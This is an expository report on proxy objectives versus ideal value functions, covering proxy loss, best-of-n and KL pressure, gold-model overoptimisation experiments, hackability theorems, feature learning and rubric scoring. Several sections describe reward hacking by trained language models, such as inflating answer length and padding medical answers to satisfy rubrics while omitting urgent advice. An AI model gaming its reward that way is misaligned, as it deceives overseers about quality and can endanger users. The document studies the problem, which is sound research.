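# Approximating an ideal value function with a simplified proxy: what is lost and how the error can be assessed

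## The target, the proxy and what counts as a loss

An ideal value function assigns every possible outcome a number for how good it is, taking into account everything that matters. Philosophers and economists call it the true utility function, and machine learning researchers call it the true reward. This report uses *target* for both. People usually decide by a *proxy* for the target, a simpler score that they can write down and compute, and hope that whatever scores well on it is also good. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists familiar targets and their proxies: education and test scores, health and step counts, welfare and GDP, good research and citations.

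The value of an education is a target that nobody can fully specify or measure. It depends on what pupils understand, what they still remember at thirty, whether they learn to work with other people, and much else. Nobody has a complete list of these things or knows exactly how to weigh them against each other. Some would take decades to measure, and people disagree about others or do not know what they think of them. A test score can serve as a proxy because a test takes only a morning and produces a number.

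A company that trains a chatbot is in much the same position. It wants answers that serve the person asking but has no formula for that. It can show people two answers and ask which they prefer, but training involves far more answers than people could read. So the company trains a *reward model*, a second model that learns from a sample of these judgements to score any answer, and then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) formally models a setting in which nobody observes the true reward, so the optimiser has only the proxy to work with.

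### Three meanings of "value function"

In philosophy and economics, a value function ranks outcomes by their worth. A ranking alone shows which of two outcomes is better but not by how much, so it cannot be used to call a loss large or small. That requires differences in value to be meaningful, and the usual assumption is that the function is fixed except for its zero point and unit. Even then, the size of a loss can only be judged relative to the scale. A loss of 0.5 is large if values run from 0 to 1 and tiny if they run from 0 to 1,000.

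Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial which actions pay off, splits the idea in two. A *reward function* R(s, a) scores a single action a in a single state s. The *value function*, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it, is the expected sum of those rewards from a starting state onwards:

V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

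The expectation depends on how the agent behaves, so the same starting state can have a high value for a competent agent and a low one for a clumsy agent. A route with a higher immediate reward can also have a lower value. For example, a route that gives rewards of 0, 0 and then 10 has a value of 10, while a route that gives 3 at each of the three steps has a higher first reward but a value of only 9.

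The target corresponds to the true reward, summed over time if there is more than one step. It is not the running estimate of future reward that many agents learn to help them plan. For a chatbot that gives one answer and receives one score, the sum has a single term, so reward and value are equal.

### Kinds of proxy

Neth describes an outcome by a list of numerical *features*, such as one person's well-being or the amount of beauty in the world. The target depends on all the features that matter. A proxy can fall short of it in several ways.

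A **subset proxy** depends on only some of the target's features. For example, a university department that counts publications ignores how significant or original each paper is. Limits of measurement often produce such proxies. Neth mainly studies these because, when resources are limited, maximising a subset proxy pushes every omitted feature to its lowest possible level.

Another sort of proxy keeps **the same features in a simpler form**. For example, the target may be a weighted sum αx + βy whose weights nobody knows, so people use x + y instead. If the true weights are α = 3 and β = 1, an option with x = 2 and y = 1 is worth 7, and an option with x = 0 and y = 4 is worth 4. Their plain sums are 3 and 4, so the proxy gives the worse option the higher score even though it includes both features.

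A **correlated proxy** is a different quantity from the one people care about, used because the two have tended to go together. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines the term for AI systems. A *policy* is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, and the *base policy* is the one in place before anybody optimises against the proxy. A proxy reward qualifies if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy produces. The restriction to the base policy matters because the correlation may not hold for behaviour that the base policy almost never produces.

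In practice, a single proxy can have several of these kinds of error. Nobody chooses a reward model's features by hand, and the model may omit some, weight others wrongly and rely on accidental correlations in its training data. Answer length is a well-known example. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe how a reward model could learn to favour longer answers from data in which longer answers happen to be better, and they report that optimised policies produced very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

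### Two ways to count the loss

Write u for the target, s* for the feasible option with the highest proxy score and s₀ for the starting point. Neth defines two quantities:

- **Ideal proxy loss** = (highest u among feasible options) − u(s*)
- **Actual proxy loss** = u(s₀) − u(s*)

The ideal loss is how much worse the proxy's choice is than the best feasible option, and the actual loss is how much worse it is than doing nothing. The actual loss is negative when the choice is better than doing nothing. Because doing nothing is also a feasible option, the ideal loss is never smaller than the actual loss.

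One of Neth's examples shows how much the ideal loss and the actual loss can differ. The target is x + y, for instance happiness plus beauty, and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither x nor y below zero. The best feasible point has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximizing a proxy that counts only x leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, a total of 4.25, so the ideal loss is about 2.4 wherever one starts. From a starting point of (3, 3), worth 6, the actual loss is 1.75. From (2, 2), worth 4, it is −0.25, so the result is slightly better than the starting point even though it falls more than a third short of the attainable value.

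Which figure to use depends on the alternative. If someone could find out the target and maximise it, but doing so would use up c units of value, it is worthwhile as long as c does not exceed the ideal loss. If the only alternative is to leave things alone, the actual loss is the relevant figure. Both definitions assume that a single option scores highest on the proxy. If several tie, Neth suggests taking the one with the lowest target value, as a worst case.

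In machine learning, *regret* is how far a policy's expected reward falls below that of a reference policy. When the reference is the best possible policy, regret is the ideal proxy loss. *Correlated Proxies* uses the term *reward hacking* only when a policy optimises a correlated proxy and ends with less true reward than the base policy, so that the actual loss is positive. A policy that does at least as well as the base policy is therefore not reward hacking, even if it falls far short of the best possible policy.

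### An example with three answers

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A language model can answer a prompt in three ways. The target is an answer's true quality, the probability that it is acceptable. The proxy is a reward model's score, which is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature that earned approval in the training data without making an answer more acceptable.

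| Answer | Probability under the base policy | True quality | Spurious feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

C has the highest proxy score but is the worst of the three. The ideal proxy loss for a system that maximises the proxy is therefore 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The base policy has an average quality of 0.743, so the actual loss is 0.743 − 0.4 = 0.343.

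The whole loss comes from C, an answer that the base policy gives one time in fifty. The reward model would have looked good in a check on ordinary outputs, because A beats B on both quality and score, and the correlation between score and quality under the base policy is 0.88.

### Measuring optimisation pressure

An optimiser can stop short of maximising a proxy, and the loss depends on how strongly selection favours high proxy scores. A language model's policy gives a probability to each possible answer to a prompt, and optimising the policy means moving probability towards answers with high scores.

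*Best-of-n* does this without further training. It draws n answers from the base policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 1 the output distribution is the same as the base policy's, and a larger n applies more optimization pressure. In Gans's example, best-of-n keeps C if it appears at least once among the n draws, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It keeps B only if every draw is B, and it keeps A in all other cases.

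A more general gauge is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) between the optimised policy π and the base policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over answers y drawn from π, of log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The KL divergence of the new policy from the base policy, measured in nats, is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier an answer has become, averaged over the answers the new policy gives. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart. A policy that always gave answer C, which had a probability of 0.02 under the base policy, would be log 50, or about 3.9 nats, from the base. Developers often train a policy to maximise the expected proxy score minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. Gans uses this method in his example, and as the penalty shrinks to zero, all the probability ends up on C.

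For best-of-n there is a convenient formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If all possible answers are ranked by proxy score, with u an answer's position from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, a single draw from the base policy is equally likely to land anywhere, so its density is 1. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near the top. The KL divergence from the base policy is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under this new density, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. At n = 100 this is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. Pressure in this sense grows slowly with the number of draws, reaching about 5.9 nats at 1,000 draws and about 10 at 60,000.

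The argument assumes a continuous ranking, with no chance of drawing the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. However large n becomes, best-of-n can at most choose the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true divergence when every answer is very improbable, as with long passages of text, and n is not too large.

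With only three possible answers, Gans's example has plenty of repeats. Put through best-of-n, his numbers give the following.

| n | Average proxy score | Average true quality | Actual proxy loss | KL, exact (nats) | KL, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 | −0.101 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 19 | 0.626 | 0.741 | 0.002 | 1.11 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 | 0.277 | 3.10 | 3.62 |

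The proxy score rises with every row of the table. True quality peaks at n = 4, where the selection mostly removes B, and from n = 19 onwards the user would have done better with the base policy. Gao and colleagues use the term *overoptimisation* for the effect behind Goodhart's law, in which the proxy score rises while true quality falls.

KL divergence is a good measure of how much a policy has been optimised within one method, but a poor one for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation and overoptimisation. This is because a policy can drift in ways that increase KL without affecting the score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and add little KL. When they plotted the true score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

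### Gold models

The tables above could be calculated only because Gans specified the true qualities. In a real system nobody knows them, and human judgement is an expensive substitute. Gao and colleagues point out that the effects are small and that fitting a curve takes many measurements, so the number of human labels needed is prohibitive. They instead use a large reward model, the *gold model*, to stand in for the target.

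Their gold model had 6 billion parameters. In each pair of answers to the same prompt, the answer with the higher gold score always counted as the preferred one. They held back a tenth of 100,000 such comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. They normalised the gold scores so that the base policy's scores had a mean of zero and a variance of one. The height of their gold curves is therefore the actual proxy loss with its sign reversed, in standard deviations of the gold score.

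The method is still in use, with larger models. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, for up to 300,000 comparisons. In some runs they added randomness to the gold model's verdicts, with errors more likely on close calls, because real judges are inconsistent.

A gold model is itself a proxy for what people want, so such an experiment measures only the gap between the trained proxy and the gold model that supplied its labels. It leaves out the gap between those labels and what people intend, and Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They cite a simulated robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model that made the same mistake as the human judges would have scored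 this behaviour as a success.

They also warn that reward models tend to be similar. If the proxy and the gold model share a blind spot, the measured loss will be too small, and there is no way to estimate from the experiment by how much. The published curves also don't give the ideal proxy loss, because nobody knows the highest gold score any answer could reach. With best-of-n, one can measure part of this loss by letting the gold model choose from the same n answers and comparing its pick with the proxy's.

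## Which features to keep, and what happens to those left out

A proxy simple enough to use has to leave out some features that matter. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a mathematical model of what an optimiser does to the omitted features. Neth's example of happiness and beauty is a small case of this model.

The model describes the state of the world by a list of features, each of them a number, and makes these assumptions:

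- The target rises when any one feature rises and the others stay the same.
- Each state has a cost, which also rises with every feature, and only states within a fixed budget are feasible.
- Each feature has a lower bound.
- The proxy depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those.

The target, the proxy and the cost are all continuous, so a small change in a feature never makes any of them jump. The optimiser moves through feasible states until the proxy score is as high as possible, but the model does not specify the path it takes.

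Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the target is the sum of these four features. Attention and screen space are scarce, so the squares of the features can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers' proxy counts only revenue and engagement. In a simulation, the target rose, levelled off and then fell. The site ended up worse off whichever two features the proxy contained.

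The best feasible state has all four features at 5, for a total of 20. If no feature can go below zero, maximising revenue plus engagement ends with those two at 7.07 and the others at zero, for a total of 14.14. A site that began at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18, would lose almost 4.

### Why omitted features fall to their lower bounds

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove by contradiction that if the optimiser settles on a state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound in that state.

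1. Suppose a state has the highest feasible proxy score, but some omitted feature k is above its lower bound.
2. Lower k slightly, without reaching the bound. The proxy does not depend on k, so its score stays the same. The cost falls, because cost rises and falls with every feature, and this frees part of the budget.
3. Spend what is free on a feature j that the proxy counts. Because cost is continuous, some small increase in j will fit within the budget.
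4. The proxy rises with j, so the new state is feasible and has a higher score than the state that was supposed to have the highest. The assumption in step 1 must be false.

This argument does not depend on the target, so it applies to an omitted feature however important that feature is. Neth points out that the proof therefore also covers correlated proxies. If people care only about x but maximise y because the two were correlated in the past, x still ends at its lower bound.

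The argument requires that lowering an omitted feature frees resources for raising the counted ones. If pupils learn to concentrate as a by-product of preparing for tests, a school frees no resources by making them concentrate less, and step 2 fails. The theorem also describes only where the optimiser ends up, not how quickly it gets there.

In Neth's example, with happiness as x, beauty as y and a budget of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, the best feasible total is about 6.64. One possible route from (3, 3) first spends the unused budget on x and then gives up y to pay for more x:

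| x (the proxy) | y (omitted) | Target, x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Giving up the last unit of y raises x by only 0.08. Starting from (2, 2), where the total is 4, the same method first raises x to 4, which brings the total to 6. It then follows the last rows of the table, and the total falls to 4.25. From either start, stopping when the spare budget ran out would have been better.

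### When leaving a feature out does harm

Leaving a feature at its lower bound is not always bad. Neth gives a case with the budget x + y ≤ 5, the target x + 2y and the proxy y. Each unit of budget adds 2 to the target if spent on y and 1 if spent on x, so it is best to spend nothing on x beyond its lower bound. With lower bounds of zero, the proxy and the target both peak at (0, 5), so omitting x from the proxy does not reduce the target value achieved.

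Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition that separates such cases from harmful ones. Their condition, which Neth calls **Compactness**, is that for every u, the set of states that are within budget and worth at least u, ignoring the lower bounds, is compact. This means that the set contains its own boundary and does not extend forever in any direction, so any sufficiently large change to the world puts it over budget or makes it worth less than u. Diminishing returns tend to make these sets compact, because past some point each further increase in one feature adds less value than is lost from the others.

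They prove that Compactness holds exactly when, for every proxy that omits a feature, optimisation can make the target value arbitrarily low if the lower bound of an omitted feature is low enough. In the happiness and beauty example, if beauty could fall to −10 instead of 0, maximising happiness would end with happiness at about 4.32 and beauty at −10, a total of about −5.7.

Neth objects that Compactness is in one way too weak. The theorem shows that optimisation would do harm if the lower bounds were low enough, but they may not be. The happiness and beauty example satisfies Compactness, yet optimisation that starts at (2, 2) ends in a gain because beauty cannot fall below zero.

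Neth also finds Compactness too strong, because no target with a worst possible value can satisfy it. If no state can be worth less than zero, every feasible state is worth at least zero, and the set of feasible states is unbounded once the lower bounds are ignored. As an example, Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which stays between 0 and 1 and ranks the states in the same order. Maximising x still leads to the same inferior corner, but Compactness no longer holds.

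He proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance**: in every feasible state where the target is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound.
- **Actual Balance**: some omitted feature is above its lower bound at the starting point, and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the starting point.

Maximising the proxy pushes every omitted feature to its lower bound, so Minimal Balance guarantees a positive ideal proxy loss and Actual Balance guarantees a positive actual proxy loss. The happiness and beauty example satisfies Minimal Balance because beauty is 3.32 in the best state. Whether it satisfies Actual Balance depends on the starting state. No feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, so Actual Balance holds when starting from (3, 3), which is worth 6, but not from (2, 2), which is worth 4.

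In practice, whether Actual Balance holds depends on whether any amount of what the proxy counts could make up for having as little as possible of something it omits. Neth suggests that if the significance of a university department's papers fell to the minimum, its research would be worse than it is now, however many papers it published. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about one case, and whoever makes it cannot measure the omitted feature.

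Neither condition measures how large the loss is. Minimal Balance requires only that some state is best, and Actual Balance requires only that states have a ranking, which doesn't show how far apart their values are. With the squeezed target, the best feasible state is worth 0.9987 and the proxy's choice is worth 0.9859. From (3, 3), both conditions hold even though the loss is about one hundredth of the scale.

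### Proxies that can never be hacked

One might still hope for a proxy that leaves things out but never puts two policies in the wrong order. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this idea precise. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π. A proxy and a target are *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_target(π) > J_target(π′)

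and *unhackable* if no such pair exists. An unhackable proxy may still score two policies equally when one of them is better.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot either cleans a room or does not, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score to cleaning the attic, worth 1, than to cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2. A proxy can also ignore differences in importance and still be unhackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives a higher score to cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than to cleaning the kitchen alone.

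These safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. If the proxy omits only the kitchen, a robot that tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads has an expected score of 0.5 on both the proxy and the target. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the target, so the proxy ranks these two policies in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Over all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score, which makes it useless, or rank policies exactly as the target does. A policy's expected reward is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards, so each reward function has a single direction in which it rises fastest. If the proxy and the target have different directions, some small change in behaviour raises the proxy reward and lowers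 the target reward. The result still holds when only policies that do well on the proxy are considered.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem for any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means it has room for small adjustments in every direction. It also corrects a companion result about finite sets of policies. If the policies' visit counts (how often each takes each action in each state) do not all lie on one line, there is always a non-trivial unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the target. An agent limited to a finite set of policies could therefore use a simplified proxy safely, though someone would still have to find it.

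This standard is very strict, since a single misordered pair makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny and no optimiser would ever reach those policies. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and leave open whether hackable proxies can be approximately safe, or safe under limited optimisation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the definition in *Correlated Proxies* is less strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable only if optimising it leaves people worse off than the base policy does. A proxy that counts only happiness is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, since it ranks (4.25, 0) above (4, 2), but optimising it still leaves someone who starts at (2, 2) better off.

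The theorem means that if an agent can act at random and change an omitted feature independently of the rest, no selection of the other features makes the proxy completely safe. A good selection can only make the losses smaller or less likely.

### Choosing features by their sensitivity

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a criterion for the selection. The *sensitivity* of a feature is how much the target changes per unit of cost when that feature changes slightly:

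sensitivity of feature i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here U is the target, C is the cost and sᵢ is the level of feature i. At (4, 2) in the two-feature example, a small increase in either feature adds the same amount to the target, but the increase in x costs four times as much as the increase in y. The sensitivity of y is therefore four times that of x, so a proxy that can include only one feature should include y.

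If the proxy contains the most sensitive features and values them as the target does, any small improvement in the proxy provably improves the target too. The proof assumes an optimiser that wastes nothing, so it lowers an omitted feature only when this frees resources to raise an included one. Each such exchange moves resources from a feature that matters less per unit of resources to one that matters more.

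The guarantee holds only locally, because sensitivities change as the features do. Starting from (2, 4), x is the more sensitive feature, and increasing it to 3.32 raises the target from 6 to 6.64. Beyond that point the other feature is more sensitive, and continuing to maximise x lowers the target to 4.25. This is why Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study changing the feature set during optimisation.

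Their other remedy is to leave a feature out of the proxy but forbid the optimiser to alter it. With y fixed at 3, maximising x from (3, 3) stops at (3.58, 3), which is worth 6.58, almost as much as the best feasible state. This works well in theory, but they expect it to remain difficult for the optimiser to keep constant the many things that nobody has listed.

Sensitivity is hard to measure for the same reasons that people use proxies. Neth points out that calculating it requires measuring how the target responds to each feature in each state, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. It also requires measuring the features themselves, some of which are candidates for omission because nobody can measure them. However, the theorem requires knowing only which features belong in the top group, not their exact sensitivities. Informed judgement may be enough where the differences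 in sensitivity are large.

### Finding features that are missing

A criterion for choosing among features does not help find features that nobody has thought of. Such omissions are easy to make. For example, a written marking scheme for a chatbot's answers might list what to include but not what to avoid. Much of the research on finding missing features comes from robotics, where a person can correct a robot arm by hand.

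A robot that learns from corrections usually assumes that the person's goal is some weighted combination of the features it already has. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that tracking uncertainty about the weights does not let the robot detect that every combination is wrong, because it only compares the combinations with one another. The paper proposes that the robot estimate how well its features explain what the person did.

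*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that checks whether the features it knows can explain a person's physical correction. When someone pushes the robot, it works out how the push changed those features, then calculates the least effort that could have produced the same change. If the person pushed much harder than that, they were probably correcting for a feature the robot doesn't know. For example, a robot that knows only the height of its hand and the angle of a cup cannot explain a sideways push away from a laptop. When the robot's confidence that its features explain the push falls below a threshold, it asks the person to teach it a new one.

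The person teaches the robot a new feature with *feature traces*. To teach distance from the laptop, she places the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves it outwards until it is far enough away. She does not have to give any numbers. The method assumes that the feature's value keeps decreasing along the trace and that, unless she says otherwise, every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest. Each pair of points on the trace therefore provides a comparison, so a trace with 31 points gives 465 comparisons. A neural network trained on these comparisons assigns the feature a value in any state, and the robot uses the original correction to work out how much weight the new feature should have.

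Bobu and colleagues first taught a real robot arm six features themselves. Four traces were enough for simple features such as height above the table, but a feature about passing between two objects needed many more. They then removed one of three features from the robot's list and compared their method with a network that learned the whole reward directly from demonstrations of the task. The reward their method learned, which included the taught feature, was closer to the true reward at every amount of data, although the demonstrations contained about twice as many data points as the traces.

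Twelve novices, all with technical backgrounds, also taught features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their teaching still led to a more accurate reward than the comparison method when a single feature was missing, but it had no reliable advantage when novices had to teach every feature. The second result is inconclusive because the comparison method had expert demonstrations on a real robot in both cases. The researchers told the novices which features to teach, so the study did not test whether people can identify a missing feature on their own.

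A model can also learn a missing feature that no one has named. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) asked 15 drivers to choose between pairs of simulated driving routes. Their model had four features written by hand (staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions) and one that a neural network learned from each driver's choices. On 75 new pairs, the learned feature improved prediction accuracy by 2% to 21% for every driver but one, whose choices the original features already predicted best. However, all the routes the drivers compared came from optimising the four original features, so the accuracy figures do not show how reliable the fifth would be under optimisation. The researchers did examine the best of 10,000 routes for each driver, and all but one were safe.

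A learned feature can also miss relevant information. The network received the distance between the two cars but not which was in front, so it assigned the same value to being just ahead of the other car as to being just behind it. When the researchers added that information for one driver, the feature assigned a higher value to being in front.

Sometimes a feature is on the list, but the person's teaching contains little information about it. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether she does not care about the distance or was not paying attention to it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) detect such features from how much they vary across demonstrations, since people keep the features they are attending to fairly steady. A language model first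 removes features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations.

In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after such an explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst test movements. Demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and showing people what the robot would currently do was no better. The gain was small and depended on giving extra weight to the named feature during learning.

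New demonstrations have to come from a person who has already had trouble showing the feature. In a later paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same team (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tried asking the person to choose between two movements instead. They divide the features into three groups before the questions begin. The robot keeps its estimates for features that the demonstrations covered well, discards its estimates for neglected features, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most, which will usually be about a neglected feature. It can also tell the person which feature to concentrate on.

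The new method was compared with a standard one that chooses questions in the same way but keeps everything it inferred from the demonstrations. Across 20 simulated set-ups, the new method's learned rewards scored 13.0% higher after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one set-up. In a study with 12 people, the corrected starting estimates and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and each helped more alongside the other. Explanations also reduced the reported workload, though participants did not significantly prefer them.

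Concentrating on a single feature eventually hurt performance in simulations with one neglected feature. The version with explanations did best after a few questions and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give it. In the study with people, the researchers told the robot which features were neglected, so only the simulations tested the whole method, including its mistakes in detecting neglected features. All the features were computable distances and angles already on the robot's list.

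## How to combine the features into one score

Two proxies can contain the same features and still favour different options, because a score also depends on the rule that combines them.

Suppose someone with chest pain asks a chatbot for advice, and a judge scores three possible answers from 0 to 1 on four criteria. A **weighted sum** multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. If the weights are equal and total 1, the result is the average of the scores. A **product** multiplies the scores together, and a **minimum** takes the lowest. A rule of **joint conditions** sorts the criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the table, an answer meets a criterion if it scores at least 0.5 on it. The first two criteria form one group, the last two form another, and each group is worth 0.5.

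| | Focused answer | Padded answer | Answer with one gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to hospital now | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Warning signs | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Possible causes | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Diet and exercise | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| **Average** | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Product** | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0 |
| **Minimum** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Joint conditions** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The padded answer hardly tells the person to go to hospital, but it ranks above the focused answer under the average because it gains easy marks for causes and diet. The focused answer ranks higher under the other three rules.

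Products and minimums have the opposite fault. The last answer is perfect except that it leaves out diet and exercise, yet it scores 0 under both rules, below the padded answer. These rules suit a list on which every item is essential. Joint conditions let the author of the list decide which items earn credit only if all of them are met, but the group scores are still added, so the last answer only ties with the padded one.

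A sum can also overlook a balanced option whatever its weights. Take three options that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two features. With weights w and 1 − w, the balanced option always gets 0.45 and one of the extreme options gets at least 0.5. The product and the minimum both choose the balanced option. *Compensation and Weights for Trade-offs in Engineering Design* describes this as a long-known limitation of the weighted sum and presents a family of rules, with an adjustable parameter, that can reach every possible best trade-off. A standard family of this type is the power mean, with weights that total 1:

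M = (w₁s₁ᵖ + w₂s₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

The weighted power mean with exponent p equals the weighted sum when p = 1. It approaches a weighted product as p approaches 0, and the lowest feature score as p goes to minus infinity. The lower p is, the less a high score on one feature can make up for a low score on another.

### Criteria that depend on one another

Developers now often train language models with a *rubric*, a written list of weighted criteria that a judge model checks one by one. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the verdicts.

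*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels each criterion as essential or additional. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly met. Otherwise it is the weighted sum. If going to hospital is the only essential criterion in the example above, the three answers score 0.65, 0 and 0.75, which puts the padded answer last. Models trained with this reward averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points more across 15 visual benchmarks than models rewarded only for a correct final answer. The two rewards differed in much besides the rule for setting the reward to zero, so the gain may have other causes.

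A gate can also be too strict. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, study criteria that earn credit although a prerequisite has failed, as when an answer scores for its use of evidence but gets the facts wrong. They reduce such credit without removing all of it. For a criterion with one prerequisite, the adjusted probability that the answer meets it is

q = p × [r + (1 − r) × λ]

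where p is the judge's probability for the criterion itself, r is the probability that the answer meets the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that survives if it does not. They set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for criteria that apply only under some condition. With p = 0.9, r = 0.2 and λ = 0.2, the credit falls from 0.9 to 0.32.

A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.4 across three benchmarks after training on the plain sum, 64.0 with a hard gate and 72.6 with this softer version. The three methods ranked in the same order for a second model. Lv and colleagues consider hard gates brittle because judges make mistakes, and one wrong verdict on a prerequisite cancels all the credit that depends on it.

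### Training on a weighted sum of medical criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports experiments on whether the sum itself does harm. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical questions, each with its own rubric. Each model wrote eight answers per question, a judge model checked them against the rubric, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. Each run lasted 300 steps, and the researchers repeated the main runs with three random seeds.

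The researchers evaluated the results on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations, using two scores. *Rubric coverage* is the score on detailed criteria written for each conversation, like those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and that the researchers kept out of training. These criteria cover whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly. A model from a different family than the training judge assigned both scores.

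After training, the 4-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Answers became about four times as long. The smaller model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the pairs they decided.

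The researchers then varied the training reward for the smaller model:

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, strongest KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
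| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric (the proposed method) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

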